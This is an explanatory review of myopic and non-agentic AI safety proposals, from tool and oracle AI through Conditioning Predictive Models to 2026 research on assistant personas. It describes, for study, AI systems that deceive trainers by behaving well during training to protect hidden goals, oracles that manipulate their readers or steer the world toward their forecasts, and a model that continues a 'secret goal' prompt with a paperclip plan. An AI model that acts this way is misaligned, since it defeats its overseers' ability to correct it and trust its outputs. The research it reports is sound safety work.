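# Myopic and non-agentic AI proposals since 2023

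## What the early proposals restricted, and the objections they met before 2023

Myopic and non-agentic AI proposals are designs that try to make advanced artificial intelligence safe by restricting what it does with its intelligence. Non-agentic designs confine a system to answering questions or making predictions. Myopic designs let a system act but reward each action on its own, so that training never favors an action for its later effects. Most safety research was instead about how to give a machine goals that match human ones. Researchers proposed the restricted designs between about 2011 and 2020, but by 2022 many of them doubted that the restrictions would hold or that anyone would accept their drawbacks. Three revivals have appeared since: conditioning language models as predictors (2023), myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, or MONA (2025), and Yoshua Bengio's Scientist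 AI (2025). Either the revivals answer the objections to the earlier designs, or researchers returned to the idea mainly because agents trained by reward had come to look more dangerous.

### Predicting, acting and training by reward

An agentic system chooses actions to bring about outcomes, whereas a non-agentic system is meant to answer questions or make predictions without selecting its outputs for their effects on the world. Its outputs may still have effects, because the distinction concerns how the system arrives at an output. For example, a gardener may cover seedlings after reading a forecast of rain, but the forecast is good if it rains, whether or not the seedlings live.

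A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers that training adjusts. To train a model to predict, engineers show it examples with known answers and adjust the numbers to make those answers more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model tries actions and receives a number called the reward, and the training algorithm makes the actions that led to high reward more frequent. This doesn't require known answers, and it can produce strategies that no designer thought of. It can also produce reward hacking, where the model gets a high reward in a way the designer would reject if they understood it.

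How far ahead this process reaches depends on which rewards count toward which action. In the usual formula the quantity that reinforces an action at step t is

G = r(t) + γ·r(t+1) + γ²·r(t+2) + …

where r is the reward at each step and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With γ close to 1, a reward a hundred steps away still strengthens the present action. With γ at 0, everything after the first term vanishes and only the immediate reward counts. That case is myopic optimization, and the number of future steps whose rewards can reinforce the present action is the optimization horizon. Outcome-based reinforcement learning sits at the far end: it rewards a whole sequence of actions for its final result. Suppose an agent sends an email. A trainer with a long horizon can give no reward that day, wait for the reply, and let the algorithm pass the credit back. A myopic trainer has to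 decide on the spot whether it was a good email.

For example, a household might want to buy a week of groceries for as little money as possible. It needs either four small bags of rice at $3 each or one large sack at $8. A question-answerer receives the prices and returns a shopping list that includes the sack, with a forecast of the total cost. Someone reads the list, may cross something out, and goes to the shop.

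A myopic agent holds the payment card and gets a score after each purchase. If the score is the money spent, counted as a loss, the agent learns to buy the small bag, which scores minus 3, over the sack, which scores minus 8. It learns to buy the sack only if the person scoring Monday's purchase counts the later savings. A long-horizon agent also holds the card, but its training adds up the scores for the whole week. The sack then totals minus 8 and the small bags minus 12, so the agent learns to buy the sack without anyone explaining why.

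Long-horizon training can reinforce unwanted strategies in the same way. Suppose an agent's reward depends on receipts in a shared folder, and the agent can obtain editing rights on Monday and delete a receipt on Sunday. Obtaining the rights brings no reward by itself, but long-horizon training reinforces it because it leads to Sunday's reward. Myopic training does not, although both kinds of training would reinforce a trick that brings reward within a single step, such as deleting a receipt at the moment of scoring. The early proposals were meant to keep useful behavior, as in the sack of rice example, while avoiding tampering that takes several steps.

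### Tools, oracles and approval

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the best-known case for a machine that only reports. He made it in his 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and a forum reposted that part as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*. His model was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one for the driver to take, alter or ignore. On his account, a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action would maximize some parameter, given a fixed set of data. The tool then summarizes the calculation for a user, while the agent carries out the action. Programmers can leave out the execution wherever they can separate it from the calculation. If more data would help, the tool reports that too, and a person decides whether to collect it.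 Karnofsky thought it was a category error to speak of such a program as "wanting" anything, and he expected advanced AI to take this form by default because nearly all software already did. He also had an intuition, which he wrote that he did not hold with high confidence, that intelligence always divides into listing options, scoring them and only then acting.

*Thinking inside the box* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, examined a closely related idea, the Oracle AI, which does not act in the world except by answering questions. LessWrong's *Oracle AI* entry lists some of the controls the paper considered: physical confinement, limits on which questions to ask, and defenses against an oracle that manipulates the people it talks to. The paper concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted system but could still be dangerous. Karnofsky complained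 that it assumed an agent trapped in a box with drives of its own, whereas his tool had none. Much of the later argument is about whether a very capable tool of this kind can exist.

Paul Christiano proposed a design that does act. In *Approval directed agents* (2014), he looked for an alternative to machines that pursue goals. Under the rule in his later post *Abstract approval-direction*, the machine gives each possible action a score V(a) for how highly its human operator would rate that action after careful thought, then takes the action with the highest score. A goal-directed machine instead has a utility function over outcomes and takes whatever action raises it. If its goal is to lower the grocery bill recorded in the folder, it edits the folder. An approval-directed machine leaves the folder alone as long as the operator would rate the edit badly after thinking it over. Christiano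 also had a practical reason for this design, because judging one action at a time requires much less of a person than judging outcomes, which in principle requires being able to evaluate the entire future.

By 2020 myopia had become a standard component of larger schemes. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger published a survey of eleven proposals that year, and another researcher, Richard Ngo, counted five that involved myopic training. Several relied on amplification, in which a person answers a question with the help of copies of the current model, each taking a sub-question. The process then trains the model to reproduce the combined answer or to win the person's approval, and repeats with the improved model. The feedback concerns each answer alone. Hubinger cared less about the training signal than about the kind of thinking he hoped to get, because a system with no goals beyond its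 current output would gain nothing by deceiving its trainers for a later benefit. His survey also covered two designs that restrict a system in other ways. "STEM AI" confines the system to scientific and technical problems so that it never needs to model people. In "microscope AI", researchers read knowledge out of a trained predictor's internals without using its outputs to act.

### The cost objection

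One objection was that restricted systems do less, so someone will build agents instead. The essayist Gwern Branwen gave this argument its fullest form in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, and half of it is economic. A person who has to approve every step limits how fast the system can work. If human review takes up half the delay in a trading decision, even infinitely fast software can only double the overall speed, and a rival without the reviewer has no such limit. In chess played by people together with computers, grandmasters at first chose the moves and used the engine to catch blunders, but from around 2007 the human partner's mistakes increasingly decided games, some of them as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. Gwern added that customers want to be at their destination rather than to get excellent directions.

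Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Singularity Institute, had already challenged Karnofsky's belief that software takes the form of a tool by default. In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012), he pointed out that a car does not ask permission before it applies stability control and that trading programs execute orders within microseconds. He argued that people overlook such programs because they notice only the ones that consult them.

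The less obvious half of Gwern's argument is that agents will also be better at prediction, because a learner that chooses what to look at learns faster. On one toy problem, a passive learner needs on the order of 1/ε examples to reach an error rate of ε, while a learner that picks its own examples needs on the order of log(1/ε). For one error in a thousand, ignoring constants, that is about a thousand examples versus seven. AlphaGo, the Go program, first learned to predict the moves in records of human games and reached professional strength, then surpassed every human by playing against itself. Gwern also offered what he called a trivial proof. An agent can always decline to act, so it can match any tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting does not help.

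Go favors his argument, since a program can easily play millions of games and each has an undisputed winner. Few questions that people would ask an oracle are like that. The economic half of his argument does not depend on the comparison with Go, though, and Karnofsky conceded a good deal in his answer to it. He wrote that someone who launches an agent in a race for power is already ignoring ordinary caution and would ignore safety theory too. His remedy was therefore security that stops people from launching unsafe agents, which is not part of the AI's design.

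A revived proposal could answer the cost objection with a system that does the work people pay for about as well as an agent does, at a similar price. The system could instead do one job important enough to justify worse performance on other work, and Karnofsky suggested that a tool might help solve the safety problem itself. If the system does neither, the proposal needs an enforceable limit on everyone else's agents.

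### The influence objection

A predictor rewarded for accuracy may steer the world to make its predictions come true. Jaan Tallinn, a programmer deeply concerned about the risk from advanced AI, raised this in a published email exchange (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011). He wrote that it is hard to mark off a class of systems that maximize nothing, because a system can have implicit goals. His example was an oracle that maximizes the probability that its answer is true. According to Gwern's summary, Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) raises the related worry that a system can make the world easier to predict by simplifying or controlling it. In the grocery case, suppose training scores the question-answerer on how closely the week's spending matches its forecast. A list of tinned food at fixed prices will then score higher than a list of fresh food that would have been cheaper and better,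 because spending on tinned food is easier to forecast.

Yudkowsky borrowed a grimmer example from a forum commenter. A patient asks a machine for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The machine replies that death is soon and unavoidable, and the patient despairs and commits suicide. The disease is gone, treatment has cost nothing, and the machine's answer is accurate by the time anyone can check it. He used the example to illustrate how a preference for accurate explanations can go wrong, but did not claim that any particular failure was certain.

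His more general point was that the line in Karnofsky's program that reports the result involves a choice, because a plan can be explained to a person in many ways. If the program chooses the explanation that will bring the reader's beliefs closest to the truth, it is selecting an output for its effect on a person, which counts as acting by the definition above. Karnofsky held that the display could follow fixed instructions without maximizing anything. That works for a route on a map, but explaining a plan with thousands of steps requires some way of choosing what to leave out.

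Drivers follow the routes their phones suggest and so change the traffic, even if nothing in the software favors that change. The influence objection applies when training or search also rewards the system for the change. If engineers score an answer against events that happened after people read it, they reinforce answers that caused their own success. Scoring answers only against records that existed beforehand prevents this. Armstrong later proposed an oracle on the same principle, which receives a score only when nobody reads its reply. A good response to the objection therefore needs a scoring rule under which an answer's effects cannot raise its score. It also has to say what the system should do when the truth depends on its reply.

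### The hidden-goal objection

A harmless training objective can still yield a system with goals of its own. Hubinger and four colleagues explained how in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). Training searches through possible settings of the model's parameters and keeps those that perform well. On a hard task, a setting that performs well may produce a model that runs its own search, considering possible plans and picking the best by some internal criterion. Training evaluates the plans but not the criterion, so the criterion only has to agree with the designers' objective on the cases that come up in training.

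A cleaning robot illustrates how the objective a system learns can differ from the one its designers reward. The designers reward a clean floor, but training happens to produce a robot that maximizes the amount of dust in its vacuum cleaner. On dusty floors, both objectives lead to the same behavior. When the robot comes across a potted plant, however, it starts vacuuming up the soil.

The worst case in the paper is a system that has a goal extending beyond the present round of training, can model the training process, and expects that process to end eventually. Such a system can protect its goal from correction by behaving well during training, so its good behavior is not evidence that it has the intended goal. Hubinger and his colleagues presented this as a theoretical possibility and had no example of a trained system that did it.

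The restricted designs limit the training signal or the output channel, so they may not prevent problems that arise inside the system. Tallinn had noted in 2011 that nearly every AI system contains sub-functions meant to maximize something. Gwern considered the danger that a tool's inner planner might find harmful strategies mostly theoretical until he saw GPT-3, a language model trained only to predict text, imitate agents convincingly. This is evidence that a model can learn how agents behave through prediction, but learning that is different from having aims of its own.

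Myopic training need not produce myopic thinking. If approval for an action reflects how useful the action will be next month, a model that reasons about next month will score better than one that does not. Ngo made this argument in 2020, and several people who otherwise disagreed with him accepted its conclusion. Hubinger argued that pure imitation was an exception, because a model trained only to imitate never has its outputs judged by their consequences, so training puts less pressure on it to steer toward particular outcomes. His critics asked what in the training would select a model that imitates a planner over a model that simply plans.

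This objection applies even if the training objective is harmless. To answer it, a proposal has to give reasons to think its training favors models without such goals, or provide an inspection method that would detect them in a finished model.

### The wrapping objection

Even a predictor with no goals becomes part of an agent once people or software act on its outputs. Tallinn put this argument most plainly when he said that connecting a trivial "master" program to the oracle creates a powerful optimizer. In his example, a loop repeatedly queries the oracle for which packets to send over the internet to minimize the oxygen in the atmosphere, then sends them. The same loop could request improvements to the oracle's own code and install them. In the grocery example, a few lines of script that pass each day's list to the supermarket's ordering page and request the next would give the household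 an agent without changing the predictor.

Karnofsky replied "Probably though not definitely" when asked whether such a small addition would turn his tool into something that acts in the world. He did not think people would be tempted to add the loop, writing that nobody sensible hooks the car up to the map. He worried more about a greedy owner who asks the tool how to take over the world and follows the instructions by hand. His point about the car has held up less well than that worry, since the makers of self-driving cars do connect the car to the map.

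Armstrong argued in *Tools want to become agents* (2014) that a tool AI might itself suggest being used as an agent. If its controller asks for the best plan within the available resources, those resources include a highly capable AI, and the most effective plan may well be to set that AI to work as an agent. The tool could recommend this without any hidden goal, simply by answering the question honestly.

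The usual defense is that a person must approve the machine's plan before it is carried out. Yudkowsky thought the important question was what exactly that approval accomplishes, and how much. He admitted that he had not got far in stating this precisely.

The later proposals can be judged by whether their safety arguments still hold when someone adds the loop. An assurance about the predictor alone does not answer Tallinn's objection. The designers might show that the predictor's good properties carry over to the combined system, or they might restrict the surrounding software, usually called a scaffold, and control who may write it.

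### The evaluator objection

The safety of all these designs depends on a person who reads the plan, rates the action or interprets the answer, and that person may be fooled. Yudkowsky gave the example of a planning machine that recommends a DNA sequence because the resulting protein will cure cancer. He wrote that people could not verify that the chain would fold into the protein the machine described. Requiring that plans be understandable doesn't solve the problem, because the explanations may also mislead. Gwern observed that habit makes this worse, because the more people trust a tool, the less they check its advice before acting on it.

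Ngo turned this into an argument against myopic training in particular. When the discount factor γ is 0, the supervisor must estimate everything useful an action will lead to and include that estimate in the action's reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning can train a Go program with a few lines of code that recognize a win. Myopic training would require somebody to know the worth of each move before the game is over, and Ngo thought this requirement would have delayed AlphaGo by years or decades.

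He then questioned whether the sacrifice buys any safety. Let M(s,a) be the supervisor's approval of action a in situation s. One can always write down an ordinary reward that makes a long-horizon learner prefer the same actions:

R(s,a,s′) = M(s,a) − γ·max M(s′,a′)

Here s′ is the next situation, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The formula rearranges the standard definition of an action's long-run value, which is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. If buying the sack receives an approval of 10 and the best purchase available on Tuesday would receive 7, then with γ = 1 the equivalent reward for the sack is 3. Every myopic scheme has a long-horizon equivalent of this kind, so if planning helps a learner score well in the long-horizon version, it also helps the myopic learner.

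Ngo argued that manipulation would also remain possible. He imagined a system that writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to include propaganda in its own favor. To judge the opening paragraph, the supervisor must work out where the book is going, and so encounters the propaganda and is slightly swayed by it. A supervisor who could not predict the book in enough detail to reproduce the propaganda would also be unable to reward a system for installing the first bolts of a rocket that will take months to build.

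Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, granted that myopic training has drawbacks and does not guarantee myopic thinking. He defended it on the grounds that a small error in a reward for outcomes can make a catastrophe the best-scoring behavior, while a small error in approval usually does not. For example, a program playing a boat-racing game circled to collect points and never finished the course. A person approving each maneuver would have stopped it early. Alex Turner added that the equivalence argument would also apply to a policy that scores actions at random, which maximizes some reward by the same algebra but which nobody expects to seek power.

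Shah's defense seems sound when the overseer can tell at the time that an action is bad. It is weaker when a capable system's useful and harmful actions look alike to the overseer. For that case, Shah relied on amplification to keep the overseer more capable than the system being trained. Ngo considered a compromise in which the overseer waits to see the outcome and then rates each action separately. This restores some of the lost performance but also some of the opportunity for manipulation, because an overseer misled by later events will approve of the actions that led to them.

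An experiment could settle the disagreement. It would need a task that the system can do and the supervisor cannot. On that task, ordinary long-horizon training would have to reward deception, while training on the supervisor's step-by-step judgments would have to produce good work without rewarding the same deception. The result would also have to hold as the system became more capable and the supervisor did not.

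## Using language models as conditional predictors (2023)

The dispute over Karnofsky's tool concerned a hypothetical machine, but by 2023 language models were a candidate. A language model is first trained to predict each next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text, a stage called pre-training. Hubinger, who had surveyed the earlier proposals in 2020, and four co-authors thought that such a model could do difficult research safely if people chose carefully what it predicted. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) suggested describing a situation in which capable people have done the research and letting the model predict what they wrote.

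Hubinger and colleagues took as given an unsolved problem that Christiano and others had described. In it, a predictor forecasts what a security camera will show in a vault containing a diamond. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a screen in front of the lens, the forecast is the same as if the diamond were safe. The predictor's internal state may distinguish the two cases, but nobody has a reliable way to read it. Anyone who chose plans by their predicted camera images could therefore choose one that ends in theft. Hubinger and colleagues asked what people could still do with the predictor, both safely and well enough to compete with other systems.

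### Prompts as evidence about the world

For a language model, the "camera" is the whole procedure that turns the world into training text. People write, websites publish, and a program collects and filters the pages. A model that predicts this text well has to represent much of what causes it. Hubinger and colleagues thought it implausible that a capable model would simulate only a text's writer, as some researchers had thought, because what people write depends on their surroundings. They did expect a model to represent nearby things in more detail than distant ones.

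On this picture, a prompt is evidence. If w stands for a possible state of the world, the probability of a continuation is

P(text | prompt) = Σ P(w | prompt) · P(text | prompt, w)

where the sum runs over all the states w. The model infers which worlds would have produced the prompt, then predicts what would come next in each, weighted by how likely each world is. Evidence about a later event also changes the inference about earlier ones: if someone digs up treasure in Toronto tomorrow, the treasure was probably there yesterday. The inference depends on what the model already represents. Told that Hubinger has left the San Francisco Bay Area, a model with little information about him might infer that he went home to his family. A model that has learned that he grew up there might infer an earthquake.

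The user can only supply observations. A prompt can present an article under the name of *The New York Times*, but it can't make the model treat the article as one that the newspaper really printed. The paper reports a test on GPT-3.5, then a current OpenAI model. Given the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", the model wrote that no single solution exists. When the same title was presented as a technical report from ARC, an alignment research group, the model predicted a different kind of document, a report that claimed to contain a full solution but didn't provide one.

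Ideally, a user could ask a model for the alignment research of 2050. A model that has only seen text from the past may instead predict something written today and falsely dated 2050. In informal tests, a GPT-3.5 model often judged newspaper articles inauthentic when they were dated after 2022, although it had accepted the same articles with earlier dates. Its judgments were also erratic. It could reject an article dated 2050 but accept it when dated 2100, and it accepted a report of snow in New York in July. The authors suggested training on text in date order, or attaching the date and web address to each training document so that a user could specify them. They did not decide whether predicting the future would be better than predicting an altered present.

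They also assumed that the predictor is myopic, meaning that it chooses each output as the best prediction of that item, never to make later items easier to predict. Such a model has no incentive to turn the world into a supercomputer to improve its forecasts, though a forecast that influences its own outcome remains a separate problem.

### When the likeliest author is a malign AI

The main danger arises even if the model predicts exactly as intended. Suppose a user gives it the opening of a paper, dated next year, that presents a complete solution to AI alignment. The model has to infer whether the paper was written by human researchers who made extraordinary progress within a year, or by a hostile superintelligent AI that published a convincing but false solution to mislead its readers. Both are improbable, but the prompt rules out the ordinary case in which no such paper appears. If the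 hostile AI is the more likely author, the most accurate continuation is the text it would write, and the user may act on it.

Some invented numbers show how quickly this can happen. Say that before seeing the paper, the model gives a 1% probability to a malign AI as the author and 99% to a human. A malign AI would write a text this impressive half the time, and a human author would do so once in 1,000 times. Bayes' rule then gives

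P(malign AI | text) = (0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 0.83

The probability rises from 1% to about 83%, because the text is 500 times as likely to come from the AI as from a person. The result also depends on how much the user asks for. With everything else in the invented example unchanged, it varies as follows:

| Chance that a human author writes such a text | Probability that the author is a malign AI |
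|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | about 5% |
| 1 in 100 | about 34% |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 83% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 98% |

Progress in AI makes the inference stronger. In 1990 an exceptionally strong game of chess came from exceptional human players, whereas by 2022 it almost certainly came from a program. Hubinger and colleagues expected the same to happen with research papers. In their one small example, GPT-3.5 wrote an article on the future of AI and ended it with a note crediting an "AI writer". They acknowledged that the model's later training might have caused the note.

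The risk exists even if the training data contains no text by a malign superintelligence, as long as the model can represent the possibility. The predictor doesn't have to be superintelligent either. A human researcher who tried as hard as possible to write what a hostile superintelligence would write would be a poor source of advice, and hundreds of such researchers could be a serious danger. Still, a crude imitation may mislead nobody, so the chance of catastrophe would be lower than the 83% chance of imitating a hostile author in the example. The authors mostly assumed the worst case, in which reading any such output is fatal.

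This danger differs from the hidden-goal objection because the predictor has no goal of its own and selects text because it is likely. But an agent would have written that text to influence the reader, so the system can pass on an agent's plan even though it is non-agentic by definition.

### Lowering the chance of a malign author

One group of remedies changes the world described in the prompt so that powerful AI is less likely to exist in it. The prompt might include news of a disaster at computer chip factories, or even of a nuclear war that some alignment researchers survive, after which they work for decades without anyone building an AI. The model must assign these events a fairly high probability, but they need not be desirable.

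The limit on this method is the chance that a malign superintelligence already exists. An AI of that kind could fake the news of the disaster as well as the research. To continue the invented example, suppose that the 1% consists of a 0.9% chance that someone builds the AI during the coming year and a 0.1% chance that it is already here. A disaster with a probability of 1 in 100 removes the first possibility. If the existing AI would fake both the disaster and the paper half the time, the two remaining explanations compare like this:

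- existing AI: 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0005
- real disaster and human author: 0.999 × 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00001

The probability of a malign author has risen to about 98%. The disaster was meant to make AI less likely, but it was itself so unlikely that a faked world became the better explanation. The disaster helps only if it also gives the researchers more time. If decades of undisturbed work raised their chance of success to 1 in 10, the second figure would be about 0.001 and the probability of a malign author would fall to about a third.

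Training a model only on older text would lower the starting probability, since fewer people could have built such an AI by then, but it would also discard recent data. If engineers keep the recent data and ask about a different past, the prompt contradicts the training data. For example, a model trained on data up to 2022, which shows no nuclear war in 2020, may treat a prompt about one as fiction.

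Engineers could also remove all AI-written text from the training data, hoping that the model learns never to predict an AI author. Hubinger and colleagues doubted this would be enough, because a malign AI could get people to write what it wanted. They also doubted the proposal to accept only proofs that a computer can check. Almost none of the work people want from an advanced AI comes in that form, and a human who reads the output may still be deceived by it. A prompt could instead describe a world whose AI developers use safer methods. This requires knowing which methods are safer, and real developers who knew that might simply use those methods.

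Another approach is to divide the research into pieces and make a separate, modest request for each. The requests have to run in parallel, because feeding one year's predicted research into the next request makes a year of progress appear to arrive overnight, which again makes an AI author more likely. But if each parallel request has an independent probability p of producing a malign author, a user can expect to get one after about 1/p requests. More requests add little risk if the answers all depend on the same fact about the world and the model has already inferred it.

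The last remedy was to limit what users ask for, since a request beyond the model's ability adds risk without improving the answer. A user could try a series of increasingly improbable prompts and stop when the answers no longer improve. *Conditioning Predictive Models* set an upper limit at whatever a group of very capable people could do under perfect conditions in a reasonable time, perhaps five years. Beyond that, the most likely author is always an AI, and according to the paper, the method does not scale to arbitrarily capable models.

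A related problem is that the model might give some probability to its training data coming from a simulation, run by a future AI that wants to influence its predictions. Prompting can't solve this, because anything a user describes could also happen in the simulation. The authors thought a fix would have to come from training the model to treat its "camera" as a particular physical process, and from tools for inspecting the model.

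### When conditioning beats doing nothing

At first sight the method looks circular, because it would work only where people did not need it. Predicting the future is safe if a hostile AI is unlikely to arise, but dangerous if one is likely.

Hubinger and colleagues answered, using an argument from earlier work by Lucassen and others, that doing nothing is also risky because someone less careful may build a dangerous AI in the meantime. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the world has a 10% chance of slowing down long enough for researchers to solve alignment. One can hope for that, or ask a predictor what the researchers would write if it happened. If the predictor puts the probability that a malign superintelligence already exists and would fake the slowdown at 1%, the chance that the answer comes from this AI is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1), or about 9%. The other 91% of the time,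 the user gets human research from a world that had only a 10% chance of happening. If the predictor's probability is instead 50%, the chance of human research falls to 9%, which is no better than hoping.

Conditioning therefore has an advantage when the model assigns a probability well below one half to a malign superintelligence already existing. The advantage is larger because the predicted researchers only have to find a solution, not implement it. For example, survivors of a nuclear war might be unable to use their discoveries, but people who read the prediction could. However, a user may not know the model's estimate. Uncertainty about what rival laboratories have built could also raise that estimate just when predictors become good enough to be useful.

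### What the restriction costs

The proposal's answer to the cost objection was reasonable for its time. Pre-training already supplied most of the best models' abilities, so developers would not have to build a different kind of system. To the argument that agents plan better, Hubinger and colleagues replied that a model can produce plans by predicting people who plan. They admitted a weakness in long chains of written reasoning, which models use to solve hard problems in steps. A model predicting a person would divide a problem into steps that suit people, although it would do better with steps that suit itself. The prompt could describe a person with the model's strengths and weaknesses, but the model would then be more likely to predict an AI author. The prompt could instead ask the predicted person to divide the work to suit an AI. That would not make the author seem less human, but it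 would suggest that AIs exist in the author's world, which carries a similar though perhaps smaller risk.

An assistant that predicts a human's answers will also say that it is human when asked. The authors considered having a second model rewrite the answers, or predicting a person who pretends to be an AI. Neither is an attractive product, and developers instead train commercial assistants to act as AIs. In the proposal's terms, this trains the model to predict an AI author, the one kind of author it was supposed to avoid.

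The safety of the method also depends on everyone who types a prompt. Training a rival model takes enormous resources, but trying a reckless prompt on an existing one takes almost no effort. Even a member of the careful team might ask about their great-grandchildren out of curiosity, or look up share prices for the year they plan to retire. The wrapping objection also applies. According to the paper, someone could probably build an agent by training a model to take whatever actions lead to predicted futures that a predicted human approves of. The paper offers no technical barrier against this. It proposes that the leading developers use the predictor quickly, for example to advance safety research, while keeping tight control over it.

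### Why a predictor might be easier to align

This approach assumes that pre-training produces a predictor. The hidden-goal objection is that it might instead produce an agent that predicts well only because good predictions protect some other goal. Hubinger and colleagues argued on grounds of simplicity that this is less likely for prediction than for other tasks.

The argument rests on the assumptions that training tends to find models with shorter descriptions and that any capable model contains a detailed picture of the world. The description must also specify what the model does with that picture. "Satisfy human preferences" takes many bits to specify, because the description has to pick out human preferences from everything else the model represents. A deceptive model can store a very simple goal, such as making paperclips, and work out while running that it should please its trainers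 for now. Training may favor this model because its description is shorter. "Give the most likely next token" is already about as simple as a goal can be, so a deceptive model's description would be little or no shorter.

There are two more reasons to think pre-training is less likely to produce a deceptive model. Pre-training rewards only next-token prediction, whereas a deceptive model must have goals about the future. To deceive its trainers, a model must also represent that it is being trained, which does little to improve its predictions early in training.

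The paper then argued that this advantage is smaller because a predictor also has to specify its camera, meaning which data it is predicting and how that carries over to new circumstances. The simplest choice may be to consider every possible source of data, including simulations, which brings back the problem of simulated worlds. A deceptive model doesn't need to store a choice of camera, because it can work out at the time which one serves its goal. But that goal also has to be specified, so the comparison depends on whether the goal or the camera has the shorter description, and nobody had measured either.

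Pre-training also builds the capabilities that a deceptive agent would need. To predict people, a model has to represent long-term planning, and later training could lead it to use that planning for its own ends. Even an honest predictor may search internally for an algorithm that helps with a hard question and end up running one that has goals. An aligned agent would try to avoid this, but a predictor has no reason to. "Conditioning Predictive Models" concluded that predictors presented the easiest version of the problem its authors knew of, but it still called for inspection tools to confirm this.

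### Training on human feedback as conditioning

After pre-training, developers in 2023 usually trained models further with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare or rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more frequent. Hubinger and colleagues asked whether a model trained this way is still a predictor. Their RLHF conditioning hypothesis is that feedback only narrows the distribution that the model predicts, much as a prompt would, so that the model now predicts text from some helpful author. Their precautions apply to ordinary assistants if the hypothesis is true, but if it is false, changing the situation described to the model may not change its goals.

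The best support came from a mathematical result by Korbak and others. Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward for how far the model's probabilities move from those of the pre-trained model, measured by a quantity known as the KL divergence. With a penalty of strength β, the ideal result of training is

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

This has the form of Bayes' rule, with the pre-trained model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. Suppose a pre-trained model gives a rude reply 90% of the time and a polite one 10% of the time, and the polite reply earns 3β more reward. Training multiplies the polite reply's relative weight by e³, about 20, so the trained model is polite about 69% of the time. As β approaches zero, the probability of the highest-reward answer approaches 1, however unlikely it was before.

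The formula describes an ideal end point. Many developers limit the change in other ways, such as stopping early, and the authors did not believe the exact result held for those methods. They also noted that a trained model that finds one well-rated style of answer tends to repeat it, a loss of variety that the formula does not predict.

Their strongest objection is that later training could discard parts of the predictor. A pre-trained model needs all of those parts because it has to predict every kind of text. A model that only ever plays one helpful character could keep the character's planning and lose the rest. It would then be an agent, although it started as the prediction of one. Mixing ordinary prediction into the later training might prevent this. A second objection applies the simplicity argument in reverse. A prompt supplies the condition from outside the model, but feedback training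 has to store it in the model. A detailed description of the right sort of helpful author may take more space than a simple goal plus the ability to work out what raters like.

Even if the hypothesis is true, high ratings do not show which condition the model has learned, because "this is a very helpful AI" and "this is an AI pretending to be helpful" can lead to the same answers in training. The evaluator objection therefore also applies here, in a new form, since the raters choose the author but cannot tell which one they have chosen.

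### What trained assistants look like in 2026

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, later reviewed the evidence in *The Persona Selection Model*. They describe an assistant as a character that the underlying model simulates. Pre-training teaches the model many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. The idea comes partly from the 2023 proposal, but they consider the strict version, in which all later training is conditioning, somewhat too strong.

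The best evidence for their view comes from surprising side effects of training. When researchers trained a model to write insecure code in reply to ordinary requests, it also began to express a desire to harm people. This makes sense if the training examples are evidence about an author, because someone who secretly inserts security holes is more likely to be malicious in other ways. When the researchers changed the prompts so that the user asked for insecure code, training on the same code no longer had this effect. Another team found a feature inside GPT-4o that largely controlled the change and also responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. These results also show that developers can accidentally make a malign author more likely through training data, even without asking for superhuman work.

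Another example resembles the malign-author problem on a small scale. Researchers started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a phrase about not revealing its secret goal, and the model continued with a plan to make paperclips. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that Claude's training rewarded this goal. Paperclips are a stock example in writing about dangerous AI, so the model probably wrote what such an AI would say.

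Other results do not fit a pure predictor. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a user's message that offered it a harmless probability question if a coin came up heads and a request for help with poisoning a city's water if it came up tails. The message stopped just before the result, and the model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 variations, the trained model leaned toward whichever outcome led to the task it preferred, while the pre-trained version stayed close to even. The model was writing the user's words, so the Assistant's preferences had affected a prediction about something else. Marks and colleagues point out that this need not mean a hidden agent, since the character's traits may carry over into other text. Even that is a problem for the 2023 proposal, because its users would rely on the model to predict events without regard to any character's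 preferences.

Later experiments also set the Assistant apart from other characters. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that trained models distinguish text they are producing as the Assistant from text they are only reading, though only if the models are large enough. Training on example answers that the model did not write is enough to produce this ability without reinforcement learning, perhaps because such training usually adjusts only the Assistant's side of a conversation. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) finds that a trained model can recognize its own writing from a sentence or two, and interprets this as recognition of the Assistant, the character that later training mainly shapes. The picture of a neutral simulator with many equal characters therefore fits pre-trained models better than the assistants people use.

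The proposal also needs prompts that reliably make the model predict a human. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) reports that models chose their own learning goals differently from people, and that instructing them to act as human participants did little to change this. The models were trained assistants doing one kind of task, so the result is weaker evidence about a pre-trained model with a carefully built prompt.

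It is still unclear how far an assistant's goals come from the character it plays. At one extreme, which Marks and colleagues call the shoggoth view after a fictional monster, the underlying model has its own goals and only plays the Assistant. At the other extreme, the model is like an operating system that runs the character and has no goals of its own. Between these, a simple mechanism might choose which character to run. Suppose developers train a model to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play a character who lies, or it could switch to one whose knowledge ends in 2020. In the second case, the system deceives its users although no character is lying, so checking the characters' honesty would not reveal the deception.

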